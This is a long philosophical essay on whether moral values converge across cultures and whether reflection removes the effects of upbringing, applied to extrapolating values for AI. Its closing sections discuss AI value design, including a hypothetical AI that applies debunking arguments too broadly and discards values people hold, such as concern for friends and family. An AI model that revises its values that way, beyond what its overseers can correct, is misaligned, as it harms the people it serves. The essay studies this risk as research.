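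Australians' and Pakistanis' views on obedience moved in opposite directions. Views on homosexuality moved in the same direction in Canada and Hong Kong, but faster in Canada. Views on responsibility in the two places nearly converged. A growing gap can therefore mean that countries' views are moving in opposite directions, or that they are moving in the same direction at different speeds.

A norm that eventually spreads to every country will first make countries less alike. If 100 countries adopt a new law one after another, and each scores 1 if it has the law and 0 if it does not, the standard deviation of the scores is 0.3 when 10 countries have the law, 0.5 when 50 do, 0.3 when 90 do, and 0 when all do. Anyone who measured only the first half of the spread would report divergence.

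The survey may cover only the first half of a process in which liberal values spread from some countries to others. Variation on the most divergent questions rose mainly up to the fifth wave and then levelled off. Among 33 countries with data for the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, with no clear change after that. This pattern fits a process at its midpoint, but it also fits a lasting split. African and Asian averages on the most divergent questions have hardly moved in forty years, so there is only weak support for the idea that those countries are following behind.

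Wealth was the strongest predictor of which countries had similar values, as Inglehart's theory implies. But getting richer did not have the same effect everywhere. Income per person doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and the early 2020s, from about $25,000 to about $50,000, while the gap between their views on homosexuality grew by half. Inglehart's theory could explain this, since many older people in Hong Kong grew up poor and would have kept the values of their youth. If so, the gap should narrow as that generation dies.

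Meanwhile, neighbouring countries have become more alike. The association between geographic closeness and similar values roughly doubled over the seven waves, from 0.16 to 0.35, and countries with similar religions also resemble each other more than their wealth and location would predict. Values spreading between neighbours would produce this pattern, as would similar conditions within a region. People seem to be agreeing more with others in their own region and less with people elsewhere.

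These results cover only 40 questions, and researchers have little reason to ask about things nearly everyone condemns, such as killing a neighbour for his cattle. A survey made up of questions that divide people will make moral views look further apart than they are.

### Moral truth as an explanation

Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, argues that moral views have moved towards liberalism over centuries. He uses "liberalism" to mean recognizing people as moral equals, respecting each person's dignity and opposing needless coercion and violence. Europe had about 35 murders a year for every 100,000 people in 1300, and has about 3 today. Medieval authorities could execute people for gossiping or stealing cabbages. No country in 1800 was a democracy by modern standards, and about half are now. Huemer finds it hard to think of any issue on which attitudes have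 moved the other way.

Huemer argues that the usual evolutionary and cultural explanations cannot account for the spread of liberal values. Genes change too slowly to explain why Americans gave up legal racial segregation within a few decades. One could explain each change separately, for instance by supposing that industry made slavery unprofitable, but then it would be a coincidence that torture, dictatorship and conquest lost favour during the same centuries, in line with the same liberal outlook. Huemer also considers the idea that people tend to become liberal once they are secure. He objects that aristocrats were the richest and safest people of their time, yet they oppressed everyone else. Still, aristocrats had rivals and rebellions to fear, and they lived off the hierarchy they defended.

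Huemer's own explanation is that liberalism is correct and people have gradually come to see it. He compares this with views about how the earth formed, on which ancient peoples differed widely but astronomers in Japan, Egypt, France and Venezuela now agree. He thinks most people's moral beliefs come mostly from their genes and culture, but at any time a few people are slightly less biased than their neighbours. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century for tolerating other religions but still refused to tolerate atheists. Once people had accepted Locke's kind of toleration, later reformers could extend it. Huemer thinks reformers tend to win because they reason better than their opponents, and because many of them are writers, professors or political leaders.

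This mechanism explains how educated reformers get their way, but it does not show that they are right. In the early twentieth century, many scientists, writers and politicians campaigned for eugenics, and about thirty American states passed laws allowing compulsory sterilization. Huemer could reply, correctly, that later reformers fixed this mistake. But if every such mistake counts as a temporary error, it is hard to say what course of history would count against the theory.

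Moorhouse and MacAskill, in their Forethought essay, raise another doubt. Modern people learned their values from the same process they are judging, so they will see the past as a movement towards the truth. This explains why the change looks like an improvement, but it doesn't answer Huemer's question of why opinion moved in the same direction on so many issues at once.

### Interests, empathy and influence

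Cofnas accepts that there is a liberal trend and explains it by what most people have always wanted for themselves. On his account, early foragers overthrew the dominant males who bullied them and made rules to stop anyone from replacing those males. As in Morris's history, farming brought back rulers, who now had armies, but most people still disliked abuse and resisted it when they could. He sees the modern trend as partly a return to an older equality, slowed because armies were hard to defeat.

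People who win rights for themselves often leave out others, who then make the same demand. American colonists declared that all men are created equal while keeping slaves. In 1780 an enslaved woman in Massachusetts, later known as Elizabeth Freeman, heard a public reading of the state's constitution, which declared all men free and equal. She sued for her freedom and won. Cofnas asks why the colonists did not see that their principle applied to her, if they had reached it by recognizing a moral truth.

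He adds that safer societies make people gentler. People who rarely see violence become more sensitive to it, and people who do not fear each other find it easier to empathize. He traces empathy to natural selection, which favoured animals that cared for relatives and for partners who could help them in return.

His account also shows that some of Huemer's evidence reflects policing rather than changes in moral views. In one comparison, about 13% of forager skeletons had signs of violent injury, against under 3% of skeletons from the Inca, Aztec and Maya states. The rulers of these states punished murder, which probably explains the difference better than a change in people's moral views. The American murder rate has also fallen by about half since the 1990s, presumably without a similar change in how strongly Americans disapprove of murder.

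Cofnas distinguishes liberalism within a society from liberalism towards outsiders. Many countries now accept, at least in principle, that all citizens are equal before the law, but none treats foreigners as the equals of its own citizens. The United States spends less than 1% of its federal budget on foreign aid, and in a 2017 survey 57% of likely voters thought that was too much and 6% thought it was too little. If people gain equality by demanding it from those who need their work, votes or obedience, we should expect outsiders to gain less of it, because they have few ways to press their demands. Huemer sees favouritism towards compatriots as a bias that is softening, since people once admired the conquest of foreigners and now merely prefer to give to charities at home. We cannot tell from the survey figures whether the softening will continue.

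Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, argues that Cofnas's explanation has a gap. Cofnas does assume that self-interest cannot lead people to moral truth, and this is open to question. If moral facts are facts about cooperation, as Sterelny and Fraser propose, people who rebel against abuse may be learning something true about which arrangements others will tolerate.

Cofnas does less to explain why so many countries changed at about the same time. Hopster (2019) argues in *Explaining historical moral convergence* that these changes were not independent. Campaigners against slavery and racism drew on each other's arguments, and campaigners for women's equality made similar appeals to rights. The American Revolution set an example for the French one, and India's independence movement inspired others. Governments negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948)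 at the United Nations when the Second World War was still a recent memory. This is much closer to one people's inheritance rule spreading than to eight peoples independently choosing the same one.

Hopster also uses the timing of abolition against Huemer. People had known the arguments against slavery long before campaigns succeeded, so recognising that it was wrong can't have been enough to end it. He cites the philosopher Nigel Pleasants, who argues from historical sources that abolition became possible only when wage labour offered a workable alternative. Huemer had called the economic explanation speculative. A defender of his view could still say that the alternative freed people to act on a truth they had already partly recognised, but then when they acted on it would depend on economic change.

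In Hopster's account, reasoning affects moral views through the demand for consistency. A dog owner who condemns dog fighting but eats meat from factory farms has to find a relevant difference between the two or change one of her views. The demand doesn't determine which view she should change, and she could become consistent by deciding that dog fighting is acceptable. Hopster concedes that consistency can make people less inclusive as well as more. He thinks other factors determine the direction, such as the experience of war or excluded groups joining the debate. In Singer's account of the expanding circle, too, the demand for consistency doesn't determine the direction.

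Hopster counts it as a strength that his account can explain moral divergence as well as convergence, but an explanation that fits either outcome gains little support from whichever one occurs. Cofnas seems right to conclude, more modestly, that convergence alone favours neither side of the dispute about moral truth. Sauer shows in *Moral Teleology* that one can give up the idea of moral truth and still believe in moral progress. He attributes progress partly to institutions that store, pass on and gradually improve norms, and denies that moral realism can account for it.

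### One wave, or several causes

Setting moral truth aside leaves open whether the liberal trend was inevitable. Moorhouse and MacAskill offer one explanation in which it was a single wave that could have gone otherwise, and another in which it resulted from economic conditions that favour liberal societies. They also suggest that globalization made conformity more rewarding, because countries with similar morals trade more easily and have less reason to fight.

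Outward conformity can turn into belief. Under heavy pressure from the American government, the president of the Mormon Church announced in 1890 that God had told him to end polygamy, which had been one of the Church's defining practices. Most Mormons now disapprove of it. But conformity can also remain superficial, as when dictatorships hold elections to look democratic. Superficial conformity may explain why governments signed so many common declarations in the same decades that their citizens' answers to the World Values Survey diverged.

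Whether liberal values depended on a historical accident is hard to test, since Europe industrialized only once. In one attempt, *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation* (2019), Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues propose that centuries earlier the medieval Western Church, which became the Roman Catholic Church, changed European psychology by changing whom people could marry. Jonathan Schulz told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that Europe's earlier family structure probably resembled that of the rest of the world. Between the early Middle Ages and 1500, the Church banned marriage to cousins and other relatives. Clans that could no longer marry among themselves broke into small households, whose members had to deal with strangers. Schulz and colleagues propose that their descendants became more individualistic, less conformist and more trusting of outsiders.

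Schulz and colleagues measured how long each country had been under the Western Church or the Eastern Church, whose marriage rules were less sweeping. They also built an index of how tightly kinship bound people in ethnic groups around the world, using features such as cousin marriage and clans. They compared both measures with 24 psychological outcomes across countries, across regions of Europe and among individuals from different cultural backgrounds. The results supported the proposal. One outcome was diplomats' parking tickets in New York. McDermott-Murphy (2019), in *Mapping the end of incest and dawn of individualism*, reports that diplomats from countries with more cousin marriage got more tickets and were less likely to pay them.

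If Schulz and colleagues are right, liberal values are partly the result of a religious policy that nobody designed to produce them, but the evidence doesn't establish this. The Church's rules may have taken hold most easily where family ties were already loosening, in which case their adoption was partly a result of the change. Many tests of the full chain, from the Church to kinship to psychology, had too little statistical power to give precise results. Countries that spent centuries under the Western Church also have much else in common, including Roman law, trading cities and influence on one another. Comparing regions and individuals within Europe reduces this last problem but doesn't remove it.

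The medieval Church's accidental influence on Europe, even if proven, would not fully explain the spread of liberal values. Japan industrialized without the medieval Church, and its answers to the World Values Survey are close to those of Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. Hong Kong became as rich as Canada, but its views on homosexuality remained different from Canada's. Wealth seems to make people more liberal, and history seems to affect how much. Jonathan Beauchamp, one of Schulz's co-authors, denied that looser families are better, since tight ones give their members a financial safety net. Someone from a clan society might keep the clan for that reason after ideal reflection, and learning how Europeans lost their clans would not make it a bad reason.

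### If human labour lost its value

The rival explanations account for much of the same history but lead to different predictions. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that advanced AI could make human work economically worthless, which would remove one of the conditions under which liberal values spread.

| Why liberal values spread | What to expect if human labour lost its economic value |
|---|---|
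| People came to see moral truths | The values last and reach groups that people still neglect |
| One wave that could have gone otherwise | Societies keep what they inherited until another wave replaces it |
| Liberal societies did better in industrial economies | The advantage disappears and the values may fade over generations |
| Countries gained by conforming | Countries adopt whatever the strongest powers reward |
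| Majorities demanded better treatment | People still want equality but lose strikes as a way of getting it |
| Safety made people more empathetic | The values last as long as people are safe and provided for |

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that none of their three alternatives would lead to continued moral progress. This is well supported for the industrial explanation, but pressure to conform might well continue, since countries would still have reasons to avoid war. People could also remain secure after paid work ended if someone provided for everyone, but only for as long as the provider chose to continue.

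If past moral progress came mostly from groups demanding rights for themselves, there is little reason to expect it to reach beings that can't. Animals cannot strike or vote, and factory farming, which did not exist in 1900, now kills tens of billions of them a year. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people might design digital minds that never complain. Concern for animals has nonetheless grown, and empathy explains this better than self-interest does.

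Oil states provide a rough comparison, because their governments get much of their revenue from oil instead of taxes on their citizens' work. Rising wealth has not weakened religion in Saudi Arabia or Qatar in the way the theory of security would suggest. These countries may not have been rich for long enough, or people there may value Islam partly as a mark of independence from the West. Norway also relies partly on oil, but it was already an industrial democracy when it discovered its reserves, and Norwegians are now unusually united in accepting divorce and abortion. This fits the view that oil money neither creates liberal values nor quickly undoes them. Norway is a mild version of the case Moorhouse and MacAskill have in mind, since most Norwegians still work for a living.

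## Whether reflection removes the effects of upbringing

Most of the people whose values changed over the past two centuries had little time to think and strong reasons to agree with their neighbours. CEV concerns what people would want under much better conditions, and it depends on the hope that better thinking would undo the arbitrary effects of upbringing. Sometimes it plainly would. A woman who distrusts the people across the lake because of her grandparents' stories may stop once she learns the stories are false. But she also inherited her sense of what counts as a good reason, which reflection can't undo as easily.

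### Growing up together

When a correspondent asked how anyone could extrapolate a person's wishes, Yudkowsky described an idealized experiment on a detailed model of the person's mind. One would add new knowledge, have the mind think for a year, and look at its opinions after fifty more years of growing up. Since CEV asks what people would want if they had "grown up farther together", these minds would also have to influence one another during those years. They would copy and argue with one another, admire some people and laugh at others, and some ideas would spread further than others as a result, which is cultural evolution. The extrapolation would therefore keep people in a culture and let that culture keep evolving, with better-informed members.

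Yudkowsky writes that CEV may "judge some memetic dynamics as not worth extrapolating", where memetic dynamics are the ways ideas and habits pass from one person to another. His example is a search for the most appealing trash-talk television show.

Less obvious exclusions can change the outcome. In Henrich and Boyd's model, people copy behavior that benefits those who adopt it and behavior that is common. Suppose a norm of helping refugees leaves its followers slightly better off (D = 0.1) and people have a modest tendency to conform (a = 0.2). If x is the share of people who hold the norm, it spreads only when 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × (2x − 1) is positive, so more than 30% must hold it at the start. If 25% hold it, it dies out. If the designers decide that conformity is not worth extrapolating and set a to 0, the same norm spreads to everyone. It isn't obvious which setting is better, because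 someone who follows the majority on a hard question may fear disapproval or may sensibly assume that other people know something.

Whoever runs the extrapolation therefore needs a standard for deciding which influences to include. Yudkowsky would take it from the people whose values are being extrapolated. The procedure could work out what definition of wisdom you would choose if you knew more and thought faster, then what definition that improved self would choose, and so on until the answers stop changing. He says it would be circular to start from what you would choose if you were wiser, because the procedure would already need a definition of "wiser".

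The method avoids the circularity, but people who start with different views may still reach different conclusions. Suppose one villager thinks that wise people listen to their elders and another thinks that they question them. At each step, the first gives the elders more say over the next definition than the second does. More knowledge would help if the elders were usually wrong about the weather, but less if the villagers disagreed about what they owe to strangers. The same problem affects judgments about which influences are good. A believer may regard sermons as moral education and satire of religion as trash talk, while a secular neighbour thinks the opposite. Growing up together might lead them to agree, but the extrapolation can't use that agreement until it has settled which influences will reach them as they grow up.

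### Practices that work for unknown reasons

Reflection can also remove practices that people need. If people keep only what they can justify, they may abandon useful practices they don't understand, such as a ban on fishing in spring whose purpose everyone has forgotten.

In an experiment published in 2019, researchers asked French university students to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a sliding weight. Its speed depended on how close the weights were to the axle and on where the wheel's centre of mass was when it started. The students worked in chains of five. Each had five attempts, then passed their last two designs and the speeds of those designs to the next student. Students earned more if both they and the next student did well.

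In 14 chains of students who passed on only designs and speeds, the average speed rose from about 124 metres an hour for the first students to 146 for the fifth, close to the maximum of about 154. Each student also predicted which wheel would arrive first in each of ten pairs. The first students scored an average of 4.6 and the fifth scored 4.5. The students improved the wheels by keeping what worked, without understanding them any better.

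Another 14 chains could also pass on a written theory of how the wheel worked. Their wheels improved at about the same rate. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only 6 received one that covered both factors, 32 received one about a single factor, and 18 received something irrelevant. Students with a one-factor theory understood that factor better than students with no theory, but they understood the other factor worse. They mostly built the kind of wheel their theory recommended, so they seldom saw how other kinds performed.

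An explicit theory can narrow what people look for, even when it is partly right, and this applies to moral reflection as well as to tradition. Someone raised to think that morality is about fairness may examine every norm for fairness and never notice that one of them prevents conflict.

Arizona State University's *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) describes evidence from outside the laboratory, a study of Hadza bow makers in Tanzania. Jacob Harris and Brian Wood interviewed 64 skilled bow makers, aged 15 to 77, in five camps. They asked, for example, how an arrow's speed would change if the bow were harder to pull, or if the string sat farther from the wood. The bow makers understood some of these effects but not others, and some of their design choices seemed to follow custom more than performance. Older men did not understand the mechanics better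 than younger ones. Yet Hadza hunters get most of their meat with these bows. Harris cautioned against treating understanding and tradition as competing explanations, because the bow makers seemed to rely on causal knowledge for some parts of the work.

Norms can also be opaque to the people who follow them. *The evolution of cultural adaptations* (Joseph and Natalie Henrich, 2010) describes taboos in Fijian villages that forbid pregnant and breastfeeding women to eat certain fish and other sea animals. The forbidden species are the ones most likely to carry dangerous toxins. Some women explained the shark taboo by saying that eating shark would give the baby rough skin. A woman who correctly rejected that explanation might then eat shark and risk being poisoned.

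Still, these cases don't show that people should trust whatever they inherit. The students could read each wheel's speed, and a Hadza hunter soon finds out if his bow is weak. Norms can't be tested so directly, and punishment can preserve a norm that does harm. An unexplained rule may protect people in ways they don't recognize, or it may only burden them.

Suppose a village has ten rules that nobody can explain. Two protect the fishery and are worth 30 units a year each, while the other eight are useless and waste 3 units a year each. If the villagers reflect on the rules and drop all ten because they cannot explain them, they save 24 units and lose 60. People who think harder without knowing more can therefore end up worse off than people who do not reflect at all. The best choice is to keep the two useful rules and drop the other eight, but that requires knowing how the fishery works.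 If the useful rules were worth only 10 units each, dropping all ten would save 24 and lose 20, leaving the villagers slightly better off.

A complete idealization would avoid this problem, but a partial one could do lasting damage. Villagers who dropped a closed fishing season could restore it once they learned that it protected the fish. If they dropped a yearly feast that had kept two families on speaking terms, restoring it would be harder, because the families might no longer want to eat together.

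### Learning how to reason

Many researchers accept that culture supplies much of what people think about. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that it also supplies some of the mental equipment they think with. She therefore disputes the idea that reason does not depend on upbringing and would lead people everywhere to correct their inherited norms in the same way. She uses reading as her model. Writing is too recent for natural selection to have given people a special ability to read, yet literate adults read without effort, and learning to read changes how their brains work. Heyes believes that people acquire other skills in a similar way, including imitation and the ability to understand what others are thinking. Many psychologists think these skills have much stronger inborn foundations.

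In the early 1930s, the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria tested how villagers in Central Asia reasoned. He told them that in the far north, where there is snow, all bears are white, and that a certain place was in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there were. Some villagers without schooling declined to answer, saying they had never been there and spoke only of what they had seen. People with a little schooling drew the conclusion easily. The unschooled villagers reasoned well about their own affairs, but they had not learned to take a stranger's statements as premises and reason from them.

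Idealization requires working out what a person would want in circumstances that nobody has seen, which is difficult if the person rejects such questions. A villager might think it foolish to say what he would want if he knew a thousand times more. Teaching him to answer such questions would change him before anyone doing the extrapolation had asked whether he wanted to change.

Leibo and colleagues treat standards of reasoning as local norms, even within the sciences, and question long chains of abstract argument. If an argument has twenty independent steps and each is 95% likely to be sound, the chance that all of them are sound is about 36%. Long arguments also give people more chances to favor what they already wanted to believe. Leibo and colleagues therefore expect outsiders to be suspicious of a community's long arguments, and consider this prudent. If CEV could reach some conclusions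 only through such arguments, its designers would have to decide whether to respect people's suspicion or correct it.

But learned methods need not be arbitrary. People learned arithmetic and statistics from others, and used them to find mistakes in the traditions they learned them from. Europeans adopted their numerals from Indian and Arab mathematicians because they made calculation easier. Societies can therefore come to share better ways of reasoning about matters they can check. This does less to settle what Moorhouse and MacAskill call free parameters, such as how far to trust a strong moral feeling.

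### People who reflect for a living

Moral philosophers have practised reflection more than most people, so their judgments are some evidence of what it does. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2015) tested those judgments in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*. One of their problems was a version of a puzzle about a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and another has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves nobody. Most people choose the certain programme when told that it will save 200, but choose the gamble when told that the certain programme will let 400 die, although the two descriptions mean the same thing.

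Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that philosophers' answers changed with the wording, and that their judgments about runaway trolleys changed with the order in which they read the cases. These effects were no smaller among philosophers than among other academics. They were also no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on these issues, or when participants were made to pause and encouraged to think of other ways to describe the case.

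The experiment counts against assuming that expertise removes influences that experts themselves would call irrelevant, although a wording effect isn't an effect of upbringing and a short pause is a poor substitute for years of thought. CEV could deal with wording quite easily by asking a simulated person the question in every form and treating conflicting answers as a sign of confusion. Varying a person's upbringing would be harder, because the actual Fred might reasonably regard a simulated Fred who grew up in another village as someone else.

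*Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023), by David Bourget and David Chalmers, shows where philosophers stand after long careers of argument. It reports the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which nearly 1,800 philosophers answered. Respondents could accept more than one answer. About 32% accepted or leaned towards deontology, the view that some acts are wrong whatever good they do. About 31% favoured consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, and 37% favoured virtue ethics, which starts from what a good person is like. Respondents agreed much more on some practical questions. About 82% thought abortion in the first three months permissible in ordinary circumstances, and about 75% thought capital punishment impermissible.

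Philosophers' division over theories is evidence that reflection does not always lead people to one view, even when they share a profession and have read many of the same books. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because philosophers get attention for finding new objections rather than for agreeing. People with different theories can also recommend the same acts, and CEV needs agreement about acts more than about theories. But the agreement on practical questions may owe less to reflection than to similar education and politics. Most respondents worked in English-speaking countries or published in English, so neither result shows what views philosophers from separate traditions would reach.

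### Ordinary people in discussion

Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, come closer to CEV's picture of people thinking together. Organizers survey a random sample of the public and invite them to a meeting that usually lasts a weekend. The participants read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small moderated groups and question experts from opposing sides. Then they answer the survey again.

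*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Alice Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2019 experiment that brought together more than 500 American voters to discuss policy proposals and compared them with a control group. Republicans and Democrats moved closer on many of the most divisive proposals and came to dislike each other less. Among Republicans, support for requiring undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to enter legally fell from roughly 80% to 40%. *Deliberating across Deep Divides* (Robert Luskin, Ian O'Flynn and colleagues, 2014) reports a similar poll in which Catholic and Protestant parents in Northern Ireland discussed schooling. Afterwards, more of them thought that people in the other community were open to reason. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's expectation that such hostility would weaken under better conditions.

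People can become less hostile to each other and still disagree. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (Christian List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) compares people's rankings of policies before and after several deliberative polls. Agreement about the best policy did not generally increase, but people's rankings fitted better on a single scale, such as from less to more protection, especially on issues they had thought little about before.

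Three fishers choosing between no closed season, a short one and a long one illustrate the difference. Ann ranks them none, short, long. Ben ranks them short, long, none, and Cal ranks them long, none, short. A majority prefers none to short, short to long, and long to none, so no option beats both of the others. Suppose discussion persuades Cal to see the question as how much protection the fish need, and he changes his ranking to long, short, none. The short season now beats each of the others by two votes to one, although all three fishers still have different favourites. Discussion of this kind would provide a clearer set of wishes to extrapolate from.

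Discussion can also drive groups apart. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie describe an experiment in which people from two Colorado cities, one mostly liberal and one mostly conservative, discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions with others from their own city. The liberal groups became more liberal, the conservative groups became more conservative, and views within each group became more alike.

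Participants in the deliberative polls had mixed company, moderators and balanced briefings, while those in the other kind of meeting had like-minded company. The effect of discussion therefore depends on who takes part and under what rules. The organizers of a deliberative poll decide in advance which influences are worth including, and CEV would have to make the same decision on a much larger scale. The polls also last days rather than decades, and mostly concern policies within one country. They are good evidence that ordinary people will change their political opinions when they meet opponents and learn more, but they provide little evidence about whether two peoples would give up the norms that each had learned in childhood.

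### Street's dilemma

People who reflected with full knowledge would also know where their values came from, and might revise them for that reason. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain the reasoning with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. In it, you believe baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have any reason to hold it. Debunking arguments apply the same reasoning to moral beliefs, with evolution in place of the pill.

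The best-known argument of this kind is in Sharon Street's *A Darwinian dilemma for realist theories of value* (2006). Street starts from the premise that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. She asks realists how this influence relates to the independent truths about value that they believe in. If there is no relation, selection shaped our judgments without regard to the truth, and it would be an extraordinary coincidence if many of them were right. If there is a relation, the realist has to say that our ancestors survived partly because they grasped these truths. Street thinks there is a better scientific explanation. Parents who felt that they had reason to care for their children left more descendants, whether or not they really had such a reason.

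Realists have defended both sides of the dilemma. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the main objections to the idea that moral attitudes track moral facts all fail. Sterelny and Fraser's account is one version of this idea. Skarsaune (2009), in *Darwin and Moral Realism*, argues that whether our beliefs about value are mostly true depends on whether pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. If so, selection led people towards many true beliefs, because it made them enjoy and value what helped them survive. If not, most of our beliefs about value are probably wrong, and realists should accept that rather than give up realism.

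Street concludes that truths about value depend on the attitudes of those who hold values. This view suits CEV, which needs no independent moral truth. But as Dale and Saad point out, creatures with a different evolutionary history would then have different attitudes and so different moral truths. If cultural history shapes attitudes in the same way, her view makes it harder to claim that reflection has a privileged endpoint for all humans.

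### Whether impartiality escapes

Some philosophers hope that debunking will remove only some of the values people inherited and leave impartial concern intact. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought it rational for people to pursue their own good and also rational to pursue everyone's good, and he could not say which should take priority when they conflict. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, use Street's argument to resolve this conflict. As Hauskeller (2015) summarizes it, the evolutionary challenge undermines rational self-interest but not the principle of universal benevolence.

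De Lazari-Radek and Singer set three tests for a moral principle. It should seem self-evident after careful reflection, other careful thinkers should agree independently, and its appeal should not be plausibly explained by a process that operates regardless of truth. Natural selection easily explains why people favour themselves and their children, but it would hardly have favoured people who gave a distant stranger's good the same weight as their own, as universal benevolence requires. They think people see the truth of universal benevolence through a general ability to reason. Natural selection favoured that ability for other purposes, but it also lets people do advanced mathematics, which was of no use to their ancestors.

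Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and impartiality*, replied that the evolutionary argument against partiality defeats itself. Anyone who wants to promote everyone's good needs some idea of what is good or bad, and the most obvious candidate is that suffering is bad. Natural selection explains that belief well, since animals that minded pain avoided injury. If an evolutionary explanation discredits partiality, it also discredits the belief that suffering is bad, which leaves impartial people without a reason to relieve anyone's pain. If people can defend that belief despite its origin, they may be able to defend partiality as well.

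De Lazari-Radek and Singer's best reply is that someone in pain knows directly that the pain is bad, whereas a mother has no comparable experience of her child's mattering more than other children. That difference is real, but a mother may say that nothing seems more evident to her than her special duty to her child. Sidgwick left open whether such a conviction is insight or only strong feeling. Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, argues that debunking arguments threaten benevolence as well as self-interest. Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, which reuses de Lazari-Radek and Singer's title, finds self-interest more vulnerable than benevolence but reaches a more sceptical conclusion overall than they do.

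Cultural selection makes the reply harder to defend. Even if natural selection cannot explain the belief in impartiality, that belief would fail de Lazari-Radek and Singer's test if it came from a cultural process that spreads beliefs whether or not they are true. The spread of religions and trade, for example, can favour fairness towards some outsiders. Children brought up with these norms might later find it self-evident that everyone counts equally, as children elsewhere find it self-evident that kin come first.

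But these pressures do little for people who will never convert or trade, so the full principle may be an unnecessary extension. De Lazari-Radek and Singer could see the extension as an achievement of reason, but a critic could say it was a useful rule applied beyond the cases that made it useful.

There is some independent agreement, which should help to decide between these views. In China in the fifth century BC, Mozi taught people to care for other families and states as they cared for their own. The Confucian philosopher Mencius objected that this amounted to having no father. Mozi's school disappeared within a few centuries, while the Confucian ideal of stronger concern for one's own family lasted. So some careful thinkers reached impartiality without European influence, but others who knew the argument well rejected it.

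### What debunking means for an AI's values

Dale and Saad argue that anyone who chooses values for an AI has to deal with these arguments, even if none is sound, because they can affect how confident people should be in different moral views. Aiming at idealized preferences does not avoid the problem, because idealized people might want to correct values that came from an unreliable source, and an AI that served them would then have to judge which sources are unreliable.

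Dale and Saad show that how a moral belief evolved can count against it even if morality depends entirely on human attitudes. Suppose someone believes that it is always wrong to waste food, and that moral truths are whatever people would accept after full information and reflection. If learning how the belief evolved would lead reflective people to drop it, then its evolution counts against it. An extrapolation of people's values that left out what they would learn about their own history would be missing relevant facts.

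Debunking could also change the procedure. Dale and Saad suggest that designers might exclude the preferences of people whose values come largely from discredited beliefs about insiders and outsiders, and might include beings whom a discredited bias had left out, such as digital minds. The choice of a fair procedure is also open to challenge, because people's sense of fairness may have evolved to support useful cooperation.

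Their examples mostly concern natural selection, which has shaped all peoples. Cultural selection is a more divisive case because it has given different peoples different norms. If designers discounted revenge because it had once protected herds, they would give less weight to the values of herders' descendants. The descendants could reply that individualism may be a by-product of medieval marriage rules, and ask the designers to discount that as well. Discounting norms because of their origins would leave few moral outlooks untouched if designers did it consistently, and would favour the outlook of whoever chose the targets if they did it selectively.

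An AI could also apply debunking arguments too broadly. Dale and Saad imagine training one to accept that prejudice against other species comes from tribal instincts and deserves no weight. It might then discard everything else that comes from those instincts, perhaps including the importance of friends and family. Hiding the arguments would not work for long, because a capable system could find or reconstruct them. Dale and Saad would rather an AI change its values too little than too much, because humans can correct a value it wrongly keeps, but a mistaken change in a powerful system could be catastrophic.

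One proposal is to give power to a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. In a small example, the members are three copies of one language model, adjusted to reason as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common-sense morality. The idea is that an argument that misled one member would probably not mislead the others, so the parliament would not act on it. If each member had an independent 10% chance of accepting a disastrous argument, all three would accept it only once in a thousand times. But if they always made the same mistakes, the chance would stay at 10%. Because the three copies learned from the same texts, they share most of their upbringing, and their mistakes would probably be far from independent.

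## What follows for AI built on extrapolated values

Like the parliament of AIs, CEV acts only where there is agreement. If cultural inheritance keeps people's wishes further apart than Yudkowsky hoped, it matters a lot how the AI handles the wishes that do not cohere.

### What CEV does when wishes diverge

Yudkowsky would have the AI leave options open wherever it can't predict what people would decide. Suppose a fishing community would adopt equal shares of the catch in half of its likely futures and larger shares for owners in the other half. The AI would wait for the community to decide.

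He also wants the AI to act more readily on wishes to prevent something than on wishes to make something happen. In his example, there is an 80% chance that people in the far future will care enormously about cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive now could understand. That is a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes, but a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today. Both kinds of wish should count for less as they become more distant, muddled or unpredictable, but wishes to make something happen should lose weight faster.

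The agreement he requires also depends on how much of the future an action closes off. Suppose a village's future depends on ten yes-or-no questions, which gives 1,024 possible futures. Blocking one disastrous combination of answers leaves 1,023 open, so the AI needs little agreement to do it. Bringing about one particular combination closes off the other 1,023, so the AI needs much more agreement. A ban on a single practice sounds like a "don't", but it settles one of the ten questions and closes off 512 futures. Counted this way, the rule helps people who fear a specific disaster more than people who want to forbid their neighbours' customs.

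If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, Yudkowsky would let the AI make a few more attempts. It could extrapolate further, until people's wishes cohere without a veto from their more distant selves, and it could try the steps in a different order. If neither worked, the AI would have to set the problem aside rather than guess. It would then call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way, so that the failure is visible and harmless.

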